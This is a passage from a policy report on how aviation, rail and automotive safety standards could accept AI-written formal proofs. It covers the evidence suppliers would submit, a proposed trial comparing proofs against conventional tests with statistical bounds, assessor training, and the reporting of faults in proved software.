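Pothon's account suggests some reasons for the delay. The committee had seven documents to write or update, and its members argued at length about how much of the old text they could change. They had also planned to write down the reason for every objective early, which would have helped settle some debates, but they finished this too late to help. A committee on AI-written proofs should agree on what each piece of evidence is for before it argues about wording.

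| Route | Who decides | Time in a known case |
|---|---|---|
| Project agreement | The authority, with the applicant | Within one certification project |
| Advisory material | The authority, after consultation | 19 months after DO-178C (FAA) |
| Amendment | The standards body and its members | 12 months planned from consultation to publication (EN 50716) |
| New edition | A committee, then the standards bodies | 7 years (DO-178C) |

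A new supplement can avoid reopening the main standard, but writing one may not be quick. RTCA expected to finish guidance on off-the-shelf and open-source software by the third quarter of 2021. That guidance, now called DO-395, was still in preparation in June 2026.

### What is open now

In December 2025, RTCA accepted its software committee's plan for future work. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) lists planned changes to DO-330 on tool qualification, DO-331 on model-based development, and DO-248C, which explains DO-178C. DO-178C and DO-333 are not on the list, and neither RTCA nor EUROCAE appears to have announced a decision to reopen them. They could be added later, since EUROCAE's *Report on plans for deliverables and future work* (2025) is meant to be updated periodically.

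A clarification would fit well in two of the listed documents. DO-330 could state when an applicant who uses a qualified proof checker does not need to qualify the AI agent. DO-248C cannot add requirements, but it could still explain what an applicant with an AI-written proof should submit.

DO-395 matters because the FAA's June list pairs it with AC 20-115E, a revision of the circular on DO-178C, again without a date. If the FAA reopens the circular anyway, it could add a short passage on AI-written proofs under DO-333, which is already a consensus standard. The European version of DO-395 is also late. EUROCAE's *WG-117 SG-2* gives a target of 30 June 2026, but the document was still a draft in August.

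The committee split DO-395 into two releases, the first covering levels C and D and the second adding levels A and B, according to RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024). When a member asked about levels A and B in December 2025, the FAA replied that it first wanted to see the finished document and how industry used it. The FAA may well take the same view of extra credit for AI-written proofs.

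If RTCA decided to reopen DO-333, it would probably begin by having a committee list the changes, as it did for DO-254, the standard for airborne electronic hardware. RTCA's *SC 243 Initial TOR* (2024), approved in June 2024, called only for a report on the scope of an update. The update itself began in February 2025, after DO-254 had been in use for more than 25 years, according to RTCA (2026). RTCA also has limited capacity. It expected to publish 27 documents in 2025 but published 18, according to its *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2026).

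In the meantime, the user group for these standards could publish one of its unofficial topic papers on AI-written proofs. According to RTCA's *Forum for Aeronautical Software*, the group can also ask for a new committee or supplement if its members broadly agree that one is needed.

In rail, CENELEC must address the comments on its draft before publishing it. Removing the requirement to test components would take a later amendment or a new edition.

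In the car industry, the ballot on part 8 of ISO 26262 closes in early January 2027. The committee then works through the comments, and a final draft normally allows only editorial changes. Anyone who wants part 6 to include conditions like DO-333's should raise them through a national standards body while part 6 is still open to technical comments. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and IEC is preparing a third. IEC normally reviews a technical specification within three years, so IEC TS 61508-3-2 is due for review by August 2027. IEC could then consider moving the chain of evidence into the main standard.

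### The evidence a rule could require

Whichever document a rule-maker chooses, the list of required evidence could be short. The draft below applies whether or not AI wrote the proof.

| The supplier submits | For the angle limiter | Do aviation texts already require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact theorem, every definition it uses, and a plain statement of what it covers and leaves out | "The result is the command, limited to ±25 degrees. The theorem does not cover running time." | Mostly. DO-333 requires a formal statement and a review of the translation, but not a plain list of what the theorem leaves out |
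| Every assumption, with the evidence for it | The sensor delivers whole degrees, as bench tests confirm | Yes, under DO-333 |
| The name of the person who approved the specification, and the version they approved | A flight-control engineer who wrote neither the code nor the specification | Partly. DO-178C requires review records and often independence, but not specifically a human reviewer for an AI's work |
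| The version of the proof checker, and an axiom audit | The Lean version, the two independent checkers, and three standard axioms | The version, yes. The audit, no |
| Everything the assessor needs to rerun the check | The proof files, the checkers and instructions | Partly. The authority can ask for records, but nobody has to rerun the check |
| A link between the proof and the program in the equipment | Matching fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the program's bytes | Mostly. DO-178C requires the supplier to identify the object code, and DO-333 requires a link from the proof to that code |
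| A plan for changes | A wider range needs a new approval, and a flaw in Lean means rechecking the proof | Partly. DO-178C covers changes to the software, but does not mention rechecking old proofs after someone finds a flaw in the checker |

The new duties are mainly the axiom audit, the rerun and the recheck after a checker flaw, which all require mostly computing time. The rerun is the most valuable because the assessor no longer has to rely on the supplier's report. An assessor without a powerful enough computer could use an independent laboratory.

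In rail, the Assessor can already ask for more verification work, which could include a rerun. Under ISO 26262, the supplier could include the whole list in its rationale for replacing a test. Neither the rail standard nor ISO 26262 requires every assumption behind a formal analysis to be justified, as DO-333 does, so the second row would add more work in rail and automotive than in aviation.

A tool from Galois and NASA shows how a supplier could produce some of this evidence automatically. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, CopilotVerifier, which works with a NASA language for writing monitors, small programs that watch a vehicle and trigger a response when, for example, a temperature leaves its permitted range. A compiler turns each monitor into C, and CopilotVerifier then proves that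 the C program triggers the same responses as the original at every step, for all inputs.

When the proof succeeds, the tool also generates an argument for human auditors. The engineer usually has to supply only the monitor, so repeating the proof after a change takes little work. The team built the tool in just under a year. The proof takes the monitor as written, so a person still has to decide whether it checks the right thing.

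### Running proofs and tests side by side

Extra credit needs stronger support than a list of documents, because nobody yet knows how often conventional tests would find a fault that an AI-written proof had missed. A trial could measure this, and it could start without a rule change because suppliers are already allowed to run proofs without claiming credit for them. As long as they also run every required test, the public is no less safe.

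The trial could work as follows:

1. The supplier registers each software module with the organisers before work begins, so that it cannot quietly drop the modules whose proofs fail.
2. Two teams receive the same requirements and the same version of the code, and do not share their results.
3. The proof team corrects its copy until the proof succeeds. The test team corrects its copy until the code passes every test that the standard requires.
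4. The teams swap copies. The test team runs its tests on the proved copy, and the proof team attempts its proof on the tested copy.
5. The organisers keep a record of faults that appear later, during integration, on a test rig or in service.

Testing the proved copy can reveal real faults that the proof missed, and trying to prove the tested copy correct can reveal real faults that the tests missed. Independent engineers should decide which faults are real, because a test or a specification can be wrong.

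In the angle limiter, a proof catches a limit mistyped as 35 in the code, but if the specification contains the same mistake, only the tests can catch it. The trial needs to count the faults that proofs miss and the faults that tests miss, and to record which type of test found each fault. A unit test for ordinary inputs may be more useful than one that engineers added only to reach MC/DC.

CopilotVerifier provides half of such a comparison. Its developers, Scott and colleagues, ran it on examples from the compiler's own test suite and found several bugs in the compiler. In one, the C program gave the sign of zero as 1, when the original language defined it as 0. But they were not trying to count what their proofs missed, so the bugs do not show which tests a supplier could drop.

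Real faults may be too rare to show much in a small trial, so the organisers should also plant some in separate copies. As well as coding errors, which a proof is good at catching, these should include wrong limits in the specification, a sensor that reports half degrees, and a processor that differs from its description.

### How many modules are enough

Suppose that in a fraction *p* of modules, unit tests would find a fault that the proof had missed. If the modules are independent, the chance of seeing no such miss in *n* modules is:

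P(no misses) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. Any larger value would make a clean result even less likely. Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

| Modules without a miss | Upper bound on *p* | Possible misses in a product with 200 modules |
|---|---|---|
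| 60 | about 5% | up to 10 |
| 300 | about 1% | up to 2 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | up to 0.2 |

The last column multiplies the bound by 200 to give an average per product. Sixty clean modules would be encouraging, but an average of ten modules per product could still contain a fault that unit tests would have caught. A single miss among the 60 would raise the bound to about 8 per cent, and the trial would need 93 modules in total, with no second miss, to bring it back to 5 per cent.

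The modules also have to be independent. If all 60 come from one supplier that used one AI model and one processor description, the same mistake could affect many of them. In the worst case, 60 modules in ten groups of near-copies provide no more evidence than ten separate modules would, and the bound rises to 26 per cent. The trial should therefore include several suppliers, AI models and processors.

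### When to drop tests and when to stop

Sixty clean modules could justify a small rule change, such as dropping the tests that engineers write only to reach MC/DC. The requirements-based tests would remain and would probably catch some of the faults that a proof missed.

Dropping most unit tests needs more evidence. Suppose 300 modules are clean and, judging by the planted faults, the remaining integration and hardware tests catch nine in ten of the faults that proofs miss. A product with 200 modules would then have at most 0.2 undetected faults on average, or about one per five products. That might be acceptable at the middle integrity levels, where a failure does less harm. At the highest level, a rule-maker could reasonably wait for 3,000 clean modules or for better results from the remaining tests.

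Faults that conventional tests miss matter too. If the tests missed faults in 12 of the 60 modules and the proofs missed none, a supplier who could afford only one method would be safer with the proof. The rule-maker should then consider encouraging proofs even before allowing anyone to drop a test.

The organisers should agree in advance on what would stop the trial:

- **A dangerous miss.** If a proof misses a fault that could kill someone, nobody should drop the tests that found it. The count for those tests goes back to zero once the organisers understand the cause.
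- **A flaw in the checker.** The trial pauses until the suppliers have rechecked every proof with a corrected version.
- **Too many misses.** If the true rate were 5 per cent, the chance of four or more misses in the first 20 modules would be less than 2 per cent. Four misses would therefore be a good reason to end the trial for that type of test.
- **Concealment.** If a supplier hides a failed proof or weakens a theorem after approval, the organisers discard its results.

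### Training assessors

The trial would also produce material for training. The organisers could prepare ten files of evidence, some sound and others with planted problems, such as a theorem that is too weak, two contradictory assumptions, an added axiom or a program whose bytes do not match. Each assessor would examine the files alone, and the organisers would count the problems found and the sound files wrongly rejected. If experienced assessors reached opposite conclusions about the same file, the guidance would probably need rewriting.

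Assessors need to read specifications and run checkers, but not write proofs. Praxis's graduates could begin to understand formal specifications after about a week of teaching, so a week of reading followed by a week of supervised practice seems a reasonable start. Harder questions, such as whether a processor description matches a chip, require specialists, whom smaller authorities could share.

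### Reporting faults in proved software

Authorities already deal with known faults through open problem reports, which describe faults that the supplier has not corrected by the time it seeks approval. EASA has proposed joint guidance with the FAA on managing these reports. But each report concerns one product, so other suppliers may never learn how a proof went wrong.

When a proved property turns out to be false in the real system, the supplier should report the theorem, how the fault was found, and whether the cause was the specification, the checker, the description of the machine or the environment. It should also say whether a test the new rules let it skip would have caught the fault. The authority could publish the reports without company names, together with the number of proved properties in service, because five false properties out of 50 would be much more alarming than five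 out of 50,000.

Flaws in a checker need to be handled faster because they can affect every supplier that uses it. Suppliers should report them within days and recheck their stored proofs as soon as a fix is available. A supplier that reports a flaw promptly should keep its credit for proofs that the flaw does not affect; otherwise it would have a reason to stay quiet.
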